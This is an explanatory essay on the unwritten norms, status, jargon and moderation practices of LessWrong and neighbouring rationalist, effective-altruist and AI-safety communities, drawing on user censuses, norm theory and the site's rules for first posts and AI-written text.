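# Status, reputation and unwritten norms in rationalist and AI-safety communities

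## The communities and the terms: norms, status and reputation

The rationalist community is a loose movement that grew up around a few blogs about reasoning, mainly LessWrong and Slate Star Codex. Its members try to hold more accurate beliefs and make better decisions, and they pay a lot of attention to probability and to known biases in human judgement. Many also think that advanced AI could lead to human extinction. That worry connects them to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and to AI safety researchers, who try to keep powerful AI systems from causing catastrophe.

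These groups have standards of conduct that nobody has fully written down, and their own ways of deciding whose arguments deserve a hearing. This matters to outsiders if people with power over AI read and listen to them. Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, wrote in a December 2025 fundraising appeal that ideas from the site had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of five AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI). His evidence is mostly a list of connections. For example, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg posted on LessWrong early on, and Habryka reports that a substantial part of Anthropic's leadership reads the site or writes for it. Habryka had reason to put the claim strongly because he was raising money, and people who read a forum don't necessarily act on its ideas. But the connections alone would make the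 site's habits worth understanding.

### From Overcoming Bias to LessWrong 2.0

The rationalist community's interest in reasoning grew out of an earlier interest in AI. *History of Less Wrong*, a wiki page by LessWrong users, traces the site to a mailing list that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, ran from about 2001. Exasperated by his correspondents' reasoning, he tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gave up and worked on AI safety alone. When that went more slowly than he wanted, he decided to train the kind of people who could help.

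In November 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began writing on Overcoming Bias, a group blog. Yudkowsky's essays there, later known as the Sequences, provided the initial content for LessWrong in February 2009, and Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as his personal blog. LessWrong ran on Reddit-style software that let readers vote on what others wrote. It grew quickly, helped by Yudkowsky's serial *Harry Potter* fan fiction. A quarter of the respondents to a 2013 user survey had found the site through the story. At its peak, between 2011 and 2013, the site had more than 15,000 page views a day.

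Then the best-known writers left. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the most popular contributors, started Slate Star Codex in February 2013, and Yudkowsky turned to other work. By 2015, according to the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, activity on LessWrong was a fraction of what it had been. The LessWrong wiki attributes this to other projects and the growing in-person community in the San Francisco Bay Area. It also mentions that writers wanted to develop a voice without asking whether a piece was within the bounds of the site. This recollection is anonymous and made in passing, but it suggests that some of the most admired contributors felt there were limits on what belonged there.

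For some years Alexander's blog was the real centre. He took it down in June 2020, after learning that *The New York Times* planned to print his full name, and started a successor, Astral Codex Ten, in January 2021. LessWrong had revived by then. Ruben Bloom's *A Brief History of LessWrong* (2019) dates the site's low point to 2015–2016, when some users declared it dead, and the takeover by Habryka's team to 2017. Authority changed hands informally. According to another LessWrong wiki page, the user Vaniver became "benevolent dictator for life" and then empowered Habryka to form a team, which relaunched the site on new software late in 2017.

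In 2018 the team added the Alignment Forum, a more selective site for technical research on AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. Habryka writes that the forum was meant to make the field's core ideas public. In 2017 a newcomer could hardly learn the field from public material, he says, because a few researchers passed those ideas on in conversation. According to the EA Forum, the team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021. It now also runs Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley.

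### Who belongs, and to what

LessWrong's wiki preserves a definition of the community that Alexander offered in 2016. He first joked that rationalism is the belief that Yudkowsky "is the rightful caliph". His serious answer was that rationalists are a tribe. They started with some differences from other people, found a flag to rally around and then developed a culture. They befriend, employ and date one another. On this view, no single belief makes a person a rationalist.

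The neighbouring groups have clearer purposes. An effective altruist may spend a career on malaria and never think about AI, and an AI safety researcher may work at a university or a company without having read a word of Yudkowsky. Volunteers have surveyed LessWrong's users on and off since 2009, and the census for 2024 included a question about which communities people considered themselves part of:

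| Community | Yes | Sort of | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 45.5% | 42.4% | 12.1% |
| Slate Star Codex / Astral Codex Ten | 33.1% | 38.0% | 28.9% |
| Effective altruism | 26.0% | 30.6% | 43.4% |
| AI alignment | 23.8% | 28.8% | 47.3% |

About half of these respondents had at least some attachment to EA or to alignment, but only around a quarter claimed full membership of either. Fewer than half gave an unqualified yes even for LessWrong. Recruitment between the groups has also declined. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, compared with 8.2% in 2020.

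Reputation can also limit who gets funding. Habryka says that the staff who evaluate Lightcone at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) think it probably remains highly cost-effective, but cannot recommend grants to it because of their funders' political and reputational constraints. This is the applicant's account, but if it is accurate, an organisation can be well regarded by the people who assess it and still be awkward for funders to be associated with.

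Nobody keeps a membership list, and estimates of the communities' size differ by orders of magnitude depending on what one counts. LessWrong had about 4.2 million unique users and 22 million page views in 2025. That is about 60,000 views a day, four times the old peak, but only about five pages per visitor over the year, which suggests that many visitors were casual. Google Analytics recorded almost twice as many users as in previous years, but Lightcone Infrastructure warns that AI agents now distort such counts and that the measured rise is probably about double the real one.

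Far fewer people are willing to fill in a long questionnaire. The 2024 census drew 279 responses, against 558 the year before and 3,083 in 2016, when the organisers surveyed the whole scattered readership. This decline doesn't show that the community collapsed, since the organiser, who writes as Screwtape, attributed the latest drop largely to having promoted the census less in a busy December. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* counts 5,975 respondents, from a blog whose subscribers all get the survey by email. Screwtape (2025), in *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, treats either readership as a reasonable approximation of "the rationalist community", and admits to doing so casually.

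The median respondent to the 2024 LessWrong census was 31. Almost half lived in the United States, 92% were assigned male at birth and 78% were white and non-Hispanic. About 58% worked or studied in computing or AI. Screwtape's *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey*, the invitation to the following round, describes the demographic data as the best available view of who is in the community. That may be true, but the people who respond are the keener users. In the 2024 results, 27% had written a post that reached the front page, and Screwtape rejected outright the idea that this share holds for users in general.

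Among those keen respondents, about 13% had found a job or an employee through the community, and 9% had been in a relationship with someone they met there. For these people, making a bad impression on the forum may also affect their work or personal relationships.

### What makes a norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gave the most useful definition of a social norm in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Put simply, a norm exists when enough people in a group know of a rule of behaviour and prefer to follow it if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to, perhaps with some penalty if they don't. Bicchieri calls these beliefs empirical and normative expectations. Because the preference depends on these expectations, the behaviour should stop if they go away.

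An implicit norm is a shared expectation about conduct that people enforce by approval or disapproval without having fully written it down. Suppose a writer opens each post with a note on how confident she is in it, as Alexander often did. If she does the same in her private diary, regardless of what others do, it is a habit. If she has noticed that other writers do it but thinks nobody would mind if she left it out, she has only the empirical expectation and is following a fashion. It becomes a norm for her once she also believes that readers expect the note from her. Moderators could make it a written rule by publishing the requirement and removing posts that lacked the note. Rules and norms often coincide, but people can ignore a written rule or follow a norm they have never seen stated.

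The definition makes norms hard to observe from outside. A thousand posts with confidence notes would show that adding them is a regular practice, but not which of these explanations is right. Asking people helps, though they can be wrong about each other. Everyone may privately find a custom tiresome but keep it up because they believe the others insist on it. This would still be a norm, because Bicchieri's conditions concern what people believe about others, but it would be quite fragile. So a member who reports "everyone here expects X" gives good evidence about their own beliefs and weaker evidence about everyone else's.

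Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, doubt that explaining norms requires preferences at all. They model a person as something like a large language model, which completes patterns from past experience. When choosing, people in effect ask what someone like them does in a situation like this, and act on the answer. Explicit norms are those that people can put into words and consult. Long repetition builds implicit norms into the pattern-completer itself, and these are hard to state. Most adults know how close to stand to a stranger, for example, but few could give the rule. Leibo and colleagues argue against rational-choice theories on grounds of parsimony, saying they can explain the same facts without stipulating what people want.

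The two accounts mostly agree about forums, and it would be hard to choose between them from posts and comments. They differ when members enforce a standard they cannot describe. An investigator following Bicchieri's approach would ask people what they expect of each other. If Leibo and colleagues are right, people could answer sincerely and still fail to describe the norm.

Their treatment of disapproval is useful whichever theory one prefers. A sanction, in their sense, informs everyone who sees or hears of it. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved badly, the remark doesn't affect the prime minister, but the friend learns something about how prime ministers ought to behave. In much the same way, people who see a comment with a score of minus twelve learn something about how commenters ought to behave, for as long as the page stays up.

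### Status, reputation and karma

Status is a person's rank in a group, and it shows in how much attention and deference others give them. Deferring here means adopting a view because a trusted person holds it, without having assessed the argument. This can be sensible, since nobody has time to check every argument about AI. Reputation is what others believe about a person's past conduct, ability and reliability. Karma is the score a forum user accumulates from other users' votes on their posts and comments.

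A computer scientist with fifteen years of respected papers who opens a LessWrong account starts with zero karma. She has an excellent reputation, but only among the few hundred people who know her work. Her status on the forum depends on who recognises her. If a prominent user links to her first comment and explains who she is, she may have everyone's attention by the evening, while her karma is still in single figures. If she uses a pseudonym, she has the same status as any other newcomer. A regular who has left short, agreeable comments for a decade may have several thousand karma but no reputation for research.

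Most people have very little karma. Among the 207 respondents who reported a score in the 2024 census, the median was 89 and only five had more than 10,000. Votes add up over years, so a high total reflects persistence as well as quality. Users with high karma can also cast votes that count for more.

### Learning the norms, or leaving

Long-standing members of a community tend to resemble one another, and the obvious explanation is that they learned to. In *Situated Learning* (1991), the anthropologist Jean Lave and the educational theorist Etienne Wenger argued that people learn a practice mainly by taking part in it, starting with small, low-risk tasks at the edge of the group, and that instruction matters less than one would think. They called this kind of learning "legitimate peripheral participation". Apprentice tailors in Liberia began by sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs, and only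 later learned to cut cloth, where a mistake wastes material. Newcomers to Alcoholics Anonymous listened to older members' life stories and gradually learned to tell their own in the same form. Learning this way requires access to experienced members, and Lave and Wenger also discussed apprentice butchers in supermarkets who learned little because they couldn't see the skilled cutters from their work stations.

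A forum gives newcomers unusually good access, because they can watch experienced members argue for months before writing anything themselves. In the 2024 census, a third of respondents had never posted or commented, about a quarter had commented but never written a post, and the rest had written at least one post. This pattern resembles Lave and Wenger's path from the edge inwards, but the census is a snapshot and does not establish that any individual followed that path.

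The rival explanation is selection. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that organisations grow uniform because they attract and choose similar people and lose those who fit badly. Applied to LessWrong, this would mean that people who already liked long, heavily qualified arguments stayed and the others left, without anyone having to learn to like them.

The census contains a small example of the difficulty. Of the 19 respondents who had attended classes in the style of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, 37% were very comfortable with "goal-factoring" (breaking an activity down into the aims it serves), compared with 11% of those who had not attended. Screwtape first took this as a sign that the classes help. A reader then asked whether the classes had merely attracted people who were already comfortable with the technique, and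 Screwtape agreed that the figures did not rule this out. The figures are weak evidence in any case, because only 19 respondents had attended and people rated themselves.

Both processes probably occur. Alexander's definition allows for both, since his tribe starts from existing differences and then develops a culture. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to follow the same newcomers over time and see whether their writing changes or whether the ones who wrote differently leave. The researcher would also have to trace the people who left, because a census of current readers will mostly miss them.

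## The reading and vocabulary expected of newcomers

LessWrong's lead moderator wrote the site's New User's Guide in 2023, when many people were arriving because they were interested in AI. The guide's reading list starts with Yudkowsky's Sequences, which come in three sizes: about 700 original blog posts, a 2015 edited collection of about 400, and a selection of 50. The moderator also recommends the Codex, a collection of Scott Alexander's essays, and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's novel, as a way to pick up the spirit of the site.

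In an older introduction for new users, LessWrong (2015) estimated that the Sequences take about 80 hours to read at an average speed. At that pace, the selection of 50 posts the moderator suggests starting with should take six to ten hours, depending on which edition the estimate covered.

The moderator defends the list with a comparison. People at a mathematics conference assume that everyone knows calculus, and members of a literature club probably expect one another to have read some Shakespeare. In the same way, people on LessWrong expect newcomers to know certain concepts. The guide gives three examples. "Making beliefs pay rent" means asking what a belief leads you to expect to observe. "Adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers" is the point that animals act on habits that once helped their ancestors reproduce, and don't aim at reproduction itself. "Conservation of expected evidence"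 is a fact about probability. For any hypothesis H and possible observation E:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

If seeing evidence E would make you more confident in hypothesis H, failing to see it must make you less confident. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that an employee is looking for another job. She expects a 20% chance of finding his CV on the office printer, and finding it would raise her estimate to 90%. If she doesn't find it, her estimate should fall to 40%. She would be making a mistake if she treated the CV as proof that he is looking and its absence as proof that he is hiding his search.

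The comparison with calculus is only partly right, because mathematicians everywhere share terms such as "derivative". Any statistician knows the equation above, but few would recognise LessWrong's name for it. Yudkowsky estimated in 2014 that the Sequences were 60% standard positions, 25% ideas that a reader could find elsewhere by looking hard, and 15% original. A well-read outsider may therefore know most of the content and still seem ignorant. The literature club is a closer comparison, because its members have read particular authors. The essays can still offer something to educated people. Alexander already had a philosophy degree when he read them, and he remembered being shocked and excited.

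### The complaint of 2012

In 2012 a new user complained that members were voting people down for not knowing enough about the site's core subjects, such as AI and "cryogenics" (presumably cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them). The usual advice was to read the Sequences, which the user called a huge investment that most people wouldn't make before joining. The user wanted a single page on how old and new members annoy each other, plus five to ten articles of at most three pages each.

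A more experienced member replied with a link to a list of fifty posts. The member wrote that nobody had to read everything, but that the site's core texts were longer than *The Lord of the Rings* and anyone who wanted to get seriously involved should expect a lot of background reading.

The new user gave no counts or links, so the complaint doesn't establish how often such downvotes happened. But other members evidently recognised the problem. The 2015 introduction opens by saying that nobody wants new users to be downvoted a lot, and that people who take part without preparation will probably be lost. It compares them to travellers in a country they had never heard of, and warns of "hundreds and hundreds of vocabulary words". It also tells newcomers that members like references, equations, graphs and vocabulary terms.

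The new user also complained that intelligent people stated obvious points to one another, a habit no reading list would teach. The user concluded that they did it to prove they had understood the points, because members were quick to take a stranger for a moron. Another member answered that this was pretty much just Yudkowsky, who had a theory that explanations should aim low. If so, the newcomer had mistaken one prominent person's habit for a norm, which is an easy mistake when he wrote most of the recommended reading.

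### Four habits of speech

LessWrong users often state a numerical credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Where other people would call an event extremely unlikely, the guide's model user puts the chance at 1% or lower. *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* (Duncan Sabien, 2023) shows why this helps by describing a group that agreed there was "a very real chance" of some outcome. In separate conversations afterwards, one member said they had meant 20% and another 80%. Giving a number also signals that the writer is willing to be held to account, since the things a person calls 90% likely should happen about nine times in ten. A single number is much less informative, and the speaker in one of Sabien's model sentences admits to "sort of making up numbers here".

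LessWrong users call the confidence note at the top of a post its "epistemic status". In it, a writer might mention ten years of work in the field, or that the idea came to them in the shower. Readers can use the note to decide how much to trust the post before they spend twenty minutes on it. It signals candour and shows regular readers that the writer knows the custom. In *Rat Traps*, a critical essay on rationalist blogs, Sheon Han grants that the note was a novel technique when Alexander used it, but thinks fans then copied it until it became a cliché.

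The third habit is naming a crux. Rob Bensinger, another rationalist writer, explains the term in the longer of two versions of his *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* (2023). A crux is a belief you couldn't change your mind about without also changing your mind a lot about the question at hand. It doesn't have to be a premise. "I'm not dreaming" is a crux for "it's raining", although nobody works out that it's raining by first establishing that they are awake. A premise also isn't always a crux, because someone can give it up and keep the conclusion for other reasons. A person who names a crux signals that they could be persuaded, and tells the other side which argument to try.

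Members also concede points in public, and the guide's first example of what sets the site apart is that people there applaud you for saying "oops". The moderator quotes a chat message that Oliver Habryka, who now runs the site, sent to a friend in about 2013. He had watched two people argue about economics on LessWrong until, after about six exchanges, one of them said he had changed his mind. Habryka wondered whether this had ever happened on the internet before. On most forums a concession slightly lowers the speaker's standing, so it is a fairly good sign of sincerity. Where people applaud concessions, conceding a minor point carries little risk and may even help the speaker's reputation. Giving up the main claim of a post is still hard, and is better evidence that someone is following the argument.

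### An ordinary paragraph, rewritten

The following invented paragraph could come from a letter to a local newspaper:

> The council should close Mill Street to cars. Shops always do better when people can walk around in peace. Bridgeford closed its high street and trade went up. The shopkeepers who object are just afraid of change.

A LessWrong user might write:

> Epistemic status: one afternoon of reading, no background in planning. My model says that closing Mill Street to cars would raise the shops' total takings within two years (65%). The main thing I'm updating on is Bridgeford, where takings rose 8% in the year after a similar closure, though a new station opened that spring and could explain some of it. My crux is how customers get here. If a count showed that most of them drive, I'd drop the proposal. In an earlier draft I said the shopkeepers were just afraid of change. Oops.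 I haven't talked to any of them.

Much of this is an improvement. The claim now has a measure and a deadline, so somebody could check it, and the writer has removed "always". The writer also mentions another possible explanation for the Bridgeford figures, names a finding that would defeat the proposal, and withdraws a guess about other people's motives.

The vocabulary contributes almost nothing to that. "My model says" could be "I think", "updating on" could be "my main evidence is", and "my crux is how customers get here" could be "what matters most is how customers get here". The first line could be "I spent an afternoon reading about this and I'm not a planner." A reader of the local paper would follow all of these, and the argument would be exactly as precise, but it would lose the special words that show the writer belongs.

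Readers can see from the 65% that the writer is far from certain, which they couldn't see from the original. But after one afternoon of reading, nobody could justify choosing 65% over 60% or 70%. The new version is also nearly three times as long.

Bensinger had a similar argument with a commenter on the EA Forum. The commenter thought that an ordinary person who heard "my model of you says you believe X" would be confused or find the speaker pretentious, and offered a plainer version of a sentence of Bensinger's that began "On my model of EA and of the larger world". The commenter admitted that the plainer version was slightly less precise, but thought the gain in readers was worth it. Bensinger replied that the opening words marked the claim as resting on his own picture of the world, so that people with a different picture could challenge it. This is a fair point, but "I think" or "as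 I see it" would have conveyed most of that.

Bensinger's better reply was that his norms don't require unusual words, and that one of them, "rationalist taboo", works against jargon. A listener asks the speaker to make the same point without a particular word. Bensinger's example is the sentence "I don't think that psychedelic therapy is a very EA research area." The speaker could mean that the therapy isn't among the twenty most cost-effective ways to improve the future, which is a claim about value. They could also mean that effective altruists would rather not fund something the public associates with recreational drugs, which is a claim about reputation. Rephrasing the sentence without "EA" makes the difference clear.

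### Two attempts to write the norms down

Sabien tried for over a year to derive a list of good discourse norms more or less from first principles, then gave up. Instead, he named about a dozen people he considered unusually good rationalist communicators, including Yudkowsky, Habryka and Bensinger, and wrote down what made them stand out. He estimates, without offering counts, that they do these things two to ten times as often as the median LessWrong user and 10 to 1,000 times as often as the general public. Because he chose the people himself, and they include the site's founder and its present head, his list partly describes how admired members talk.

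Sabien gives ten guidelines. Among other things, writers should avoid straightforwardly false statements, separate what they observed from what they inferred, say how confident they are, keep at least two explanations in mind, and let others restate a clumsy point. For example, Sabien would replace "Keto works" with what the speaker ate, for how long, and how much weight they lost. He also wants members to treat requests for clarification as friendly, including "can you tell me why you believe that?", which many people would hear as hostile.

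Bensinger liked the list, but it didn't match his own idea of the basics, so he wrote another. His also has ten items, and the two lists overlap a good deal on confidence, alternative explanations and the separation of observation from inference. The two writers disagree most about how binding such a list should be. Sabien puts the burden of proof on anyone who breaks a guideline, who should have a specific reason and be willing to discuss it. He reports that when people object that they will never say anything if posting takes this much effort, the response is often "correct, thank you". Bensinger named his items with nouns such as "purpose-minding" and "goodwill" because he wanted readers to consider them as ideas rather than obey them as commands. He also thought it would be friendlier to tell someone that a comment fell short on goodwill than to order them to show some.

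Sabien and Bensinger also have different rules on honesty. Sabien's first guideline rules out false statements, even an exaggeration that misleads nobody, such as "everybody has eyes". Bensinger's rule is never to steer people towards less accurate beliefs. It forbids true but misleading statements, and would probably allow "everybody has eyes". On good faith, Sabien asks people to behave as if the other person is also seeking the truth, and to give them a couple of extra chances if they seem not to be. Bensinger asks for civility and forgiveness, but notes that this doesn't require believing that everyone is honest.

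Other members objected to the whole exercise. One complained that Sabien had in effect put up a sign in a shared garden that newcomers would assume they had to obey, though regulars would know they could ignore it. Zack M. Davis (2023), in *"Rationalist Discourse" Is Like "Physicist Motors"*, thought most of the advice on both lists sensible but rejected the label. He argued that the laws of probability apply to every conversation, just as physics explains why a motor is inefficient, yet nobody speaks of "physicist motors". A later reviewer of Bensinger's list also disputed some of its content. The reviewer wrote that having two people argue assigned sides can be a healthy way to find the truth, and that it may be right to lead someone from an accurate but empty picture to a less accurate one that they can use.

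The complaint about the garden sign was reasonable. The New User's Guide, published a few months later, links to both lists, with a note that they are not official guidelines but are "suggestive of the culture around here". Newcomers therefore find the lists in an official document and have to guess how binding they are. The lists also show how hard it is to state an implicit norm, since Sabien and Bensinger described the practice differently even though Sabien considered Bensinger a model of it.

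### How newcomers pick up a language

In 2013 Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues studied whether members of two beer-review websites changed their language over time. Both sites had existed for more than ten years and had several thousand contributors, and the researchers could download every post and see who wrote it. They studied people who had written at least 50 posts.

To measure how far a person's language was from everyone else's, they built a statistical model of each site's language for every month. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of the field, explains that they then calculated each post's "cross-entropy", which shows how surprising its wording is under that month's model. In the simplest version, each word scores log2(1/p), where p is the word's share of everything written on the site that month, and the post's score is the average over its words.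 Suppose reviewers are switching from "aroma" to the abbreviation "S", for smell. If "S" now makes up one word in 64 and "aroma" one in 1,024, then "S" scores 6 and "aroma" scores 10. As others switch, a reviewer who keeps using "aroma" moves further from the community's language even though their own wording stays the same.

Members' posts at first moved closer to the site's language, but members later stopped adapting while the language kept changing. A post on the lexicographer Adam Kilgarriff's blog, *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, adds that once newcomers had mastered the local language, they often began to play with it and were quick to take up new expressions. This openness typically peaked about a third of the way through a person's time on the site, whether they stayed for one year or ten.

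The first phase is good evidence of learning, because the same people changed. It doesn't rule out selection, since anyone who left after a cold reception never reached 50 posts. Other studies support the first phase. According to *Computational Sociolinguistics*, members of a breast cancer forum conformed more and more to its language during their first year.

The second phase seems to depend on the community. Tan and Lee (2015), in *All Who Wander*, followed 157,000 Reddit users who had each written at least 50 posts across the site's forums. Their use of common topic words kept getting closer to that of the forums where they posted, and their language overall did not drift away. The users who later left Reddit had matched the local language better than those who stayed, so fluency is not a reliable sign of commitment. *The Status Gradient of Trends in Social Media* (2016) reports a rise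 and later fall in the use of trending words in many communities, but users of Reddit's gaming forum used such words most at the very beginning. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017) reports that when a platform banned hashtags that promoted eating disorders, newcomers led the change to altered spellings while older members went back to the standard ones.

None of these studies covers LessWrong, and their findings may not apply there. Many of its readers have never written anything on the site, so people may do much of their adapting before there is any writing to measure. Its newcomers also study a fixed set of old essays, which probably keeps old expressions in use for longer than on a beer site. Word counts also can't show whether a person understands conservation of expected evidence or has only picked up the phrase.

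### Time saved and people lost

Shared concepts save time. If both people in an argument know why the absence of evidence has to count for something, one of them can point out the error in a sentence, and the discussion can move on to whatever is new. Sabien adds that shorthand works only between people who already know the full idea, while a novice may find the short version clear and confidently take it to mean something else. This is a good argument for asking people to read first. A strong local culture may also help a forum survive. Zhang, Hamilton and colleagues (2017), in *Community Identity and User Engagement in a Multi-Community Landscape*, found that Reddit communities with a distinctive identity were more likely to keep their users. But in those same communities, established members engaged more with specialised content than newcomers did, so a distinctive culture may also make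 it harder for new people to join in.

Some newcomers have much less time for the reading than others. At half an hour a day, 80 hours of reading takes more than five months. A student can finish it in a summer, but someone with small children and a demanding job probably can't, even if they know more about the subject. The reading also favors people who like its style. Yudkowsky's essays contain phrases from anime and a good deal of autobiography, and the recommended novel is fan fiction. Someone with a good argument about AI may dislike all of that.

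Reddit's science forum may have a similar problem. Its active contributors are mostly people already involved in science, and *Explain like I am a Scientist* suggests that specialised language may keep others away. Han thinks insiders are hurt too, because rationalists write as though every reader were already one of them, and people resist being persuaded by someone who doesn't speak their dialect. He also finds that the bloggers share a second, unofficial reading list, with books such as *Seeing Like a State* and *The Power Broker*, and mostly cite one another. Han read the blogs for years but never joined LessWrong or went to a meetup, so he is a better source on their writing than on how members treat newcomers.

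On balance, the defence is convincing about expecting newcomers to know the ideas, but weak about expecting them to know the names. Someone who has never met the standard objections to a view will waste other people's time, and a few hours of reading is a modest thing to ask. But if Yudkowsky's own estimate is roughly right, a well-read outsider could find 85% of the Sequences elsewhere, so they mostly lack the labels. Bensinger's critic on the EA Forum sensibly suggested favouring terms whose meaning a newcomer can guess. "Typical mind fallacy", the habit of assuming that other people's minds work like one's own, is a good term by that test. "Inferential gap", the background a listener would need before an argument made sense, is worse because people usually have to read another essay to understand it, and a plain explanation would be better.

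A researcher could fairly easily test how much the labels matter by posting the same arguments on LessWrong under new accounts, some in the local vocabulary and some in plain English, and comparing the votes.

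## How LessWrong judges a first post

In the spring of 2023 LessWrong had about twice as much traffic as a year earlier. ChatGPT was a few months old, *Time* had just printed an article by Yudkowsky on the dangers of AI, and many newcomers came to the site to discuss the subject. The moderators were downvoting far more new posts than before. One of them worried that newcomers were different as well as more numerous. While the site was obscure, people mostly heard of it through related blogs, so they were likely to fit in. Now they could come from a search engine or a newspaper link.

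Until then the moderators had approved almost anything earnest and readable, and downvoted what they thought was bad. That spring one of them sketched a scale from level 0, for spam, to level 7, for work by the very top researchers. The site had been accepting posts from level 2 up, meaning those that were reasonably well written or at least sincere. Level 3 was for posts that didn't seem badly wrong or confused, and level 4 for those that went beyond beginners' questions. The moderator proposed a new cutoff somewhere between 2.5 and 4, and expected to raise it if many more people came.

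The argument for adjusting the standard for first posts is that moderators will make mistakes wherever they set it. With a stricter standard, they reject more good posts and accept fewer bad ones. They can be lenient when few newcomers arrive, because a handful of bad posts does little harm, but when hundreds arrive, bad posts can crowd out everything else. This is sensible, but it means that a newcomer's chances depend partly on how many others arrive that month, so a post that failed in 2023 might have passed in 2021.

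### From submission to approval

A moderator reads every first post and first comment before it appears. The New User's Guide lists what the moderators look for. The writer should show a grasp of the reasoning taught in the recommended reading, or at least not contradict it. The post should make its purpose clear early and take account of what members have already written on the topic. It should also be written for the people on the site, which many posts copied from personal blogs are not. Posts about AI have to meet a higher standard. Strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another.

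Some of these criteria exist to save the moderators time. One moderator compared a first post to a university admissions essay, and wanted to learn within about three sentences who the post was for and what it argued. Long manifestos and short stories do badly because nobody can judge them quickly. The guide says established members can get away with a literary opening that doesn't start with the main point, because people already know they have good things to say.

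When moderators reject a post, they tick one or more standard reasons, and the writer receives a longer explanation of each, sometimes with a personal note. LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section*, the 2023 announcement of the system, reproduces several of these explanations. "Missing some rationality basics" tells the writer to focus on predictions, define terms clearly and express uncertainty, preferably in numbers. "Somewhat offtopic crosspost" suggests rewriting the piece in a style aimed more at truth than at persuading or entertaining. The whole explanation for "Gratuitously Offensive" is "Yo, c'mon." For many newcomers, this must be the first time anyone has told them which expectation they failed to meet.

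The site displays rejected posts and comments on a public page, usually with the reason and without the writer's username. The moderators built the page because they didn't want many people to waste time voting on bad posts, but also didn't want to block posts in private, where nobody could catch their mistakes. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can message the moderators, raise it in the monthly open thread or write a post about it. The moderators promised in their announcement to listen to objections, but not to make changes.

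LessWrong also argued that newcomers should feel less afraid under this system, since the worst that could happen was some feedback from the moderators instead of downvotes from a crowd. At least one newcomer, who had found the downvotes and criticism of his first posts jarring, wrote that he would much rather have had a clear rejection.

LessWrong's *Moderation Log* records how moderators apply the reasons for rejection. One rejected post, on sycophancy (the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users), opened with a conventional academic abstract. The moderators objected that an abstract should be "actually short" or broken into several paragraphs. They rejected another post as "Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content" although the writer mentioned near the start defending a doctoral thesis on neural networks in 2011. The post may well have been weak, but the doctorate evidently didn't protect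 it. In another rejection, they wrote "I can't tell offhand if there is novel stuff here", which puts the burden of proof on the newcomer. They also rejected comments, including "Looks delicious" and "I agree with you."

After a writer's first post passes, the moderators watch their next few contributions before giving what the guide calls a more "full approval", after which the person's writing appears without review. Software flags a member for another review if their karma falls below zero or readers downvote several of their submissions in a row.

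### Why posts about AI face a higher bar

The guide says the standard is higher because so many people arrive wanting to discuss AI, and because of a fear of losing whatever makes the site good at intellectual progress. In the standard rejection message, the moderators ask for good reasoning, a new and interesting point, new evidence or a contribution that builds on earlier discussion.

In 2023, one moderator said that a writer whose post had failed to meet that standard should read for about 16 hours, spend four hours thinking about one sub-question they couldn't already answer, and then write up the result. The moderator was content to lose people who seemed confused and wouldn't put in those 20 hours.

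The same moderator listed the arguments that came up too often. Some newcomers proposed an AI that does nothing, which the moderator compared to a very expensive rock, because other people would still build AIs that do things. Others proposed giving an AI a kindly instruction in English, without explaining how to make it obey. Some argued badly that the problem was hopeless. People who had read the *Time* article came to say that LessWrong's members were a doomsday cult. The moderator thought this was a fairly reasonable first reaction to an extreme-sounding claim, but so many people had already posted it that another post added nothing.

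A newcomer with an academic background objected that LessWrong itself fails the standards of the fields it discusses and often reinvents their concepts. The newcomer argued that setting the bar too high would lose people with relevant knowledge from elsewhere, and that explaining the basics to outsiders could help members find errors in ideas they took for granted. A moderator replied that such explaining works while newcomers are few relative to existing members, but stops working when newcomers threaten to outnumber them.

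Some newcomers rejected by LessWrong complained on the EA Forum. In August 2023, one posted *Issue with AI alignment* there, describing diversity of opinion as a competitive advantage and asking how many others LessWrong had rejected in a similar way. The writer had wanted feedback from people who knew the subject, and thought a personal blog wouldn't have attracted any.

The moderators say they try hard not to reject a post because they disagree with it. Their list of tired arguments supports this to some extent, since it includes arguments from pessimists as well as sceptics. They also say that critics who understand members' reasons for a view and attack those reasons are likely to get upvotes. But the rule is harder on sceptics. Someone who agrees that AI is dangerous can build on the site's standard arguments, while someone who disagrees has to find and answer them first. The moderators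 then judge whether the answer is good enough, and according to the guide they mostly work on the site because they want powerful AI to turn out well. A sceptic with 20 hours to spare can still get a hearing, but one with only an afternoon, who may be an expert in another field, probably can't.

### The first rules on text written by language models

By early 2025, according to Habryka, LessWrong was receiving four or five posts a day written by language models, and these were clearly much worse than the others. In March the site published a policy that let members use AI as an assistant if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result and left out anything they hadn't checked or didn't understand. As a rough guide, they should spend at least one minute per 50 words. They also had to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. Raw output was allowed if the writer labelled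 it and put it in a section that readers had to click to open.

In *Raemon's Shortform*, a running series of notes, the moderator Raemon reported later that year that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an "emergent" being they said they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. Judging by a colleague's table, the average over the previous month was closer to eight a day, up from less than one in earlier periods. One reader spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to publish this kind of writing, and all of them suggested LessWrong.

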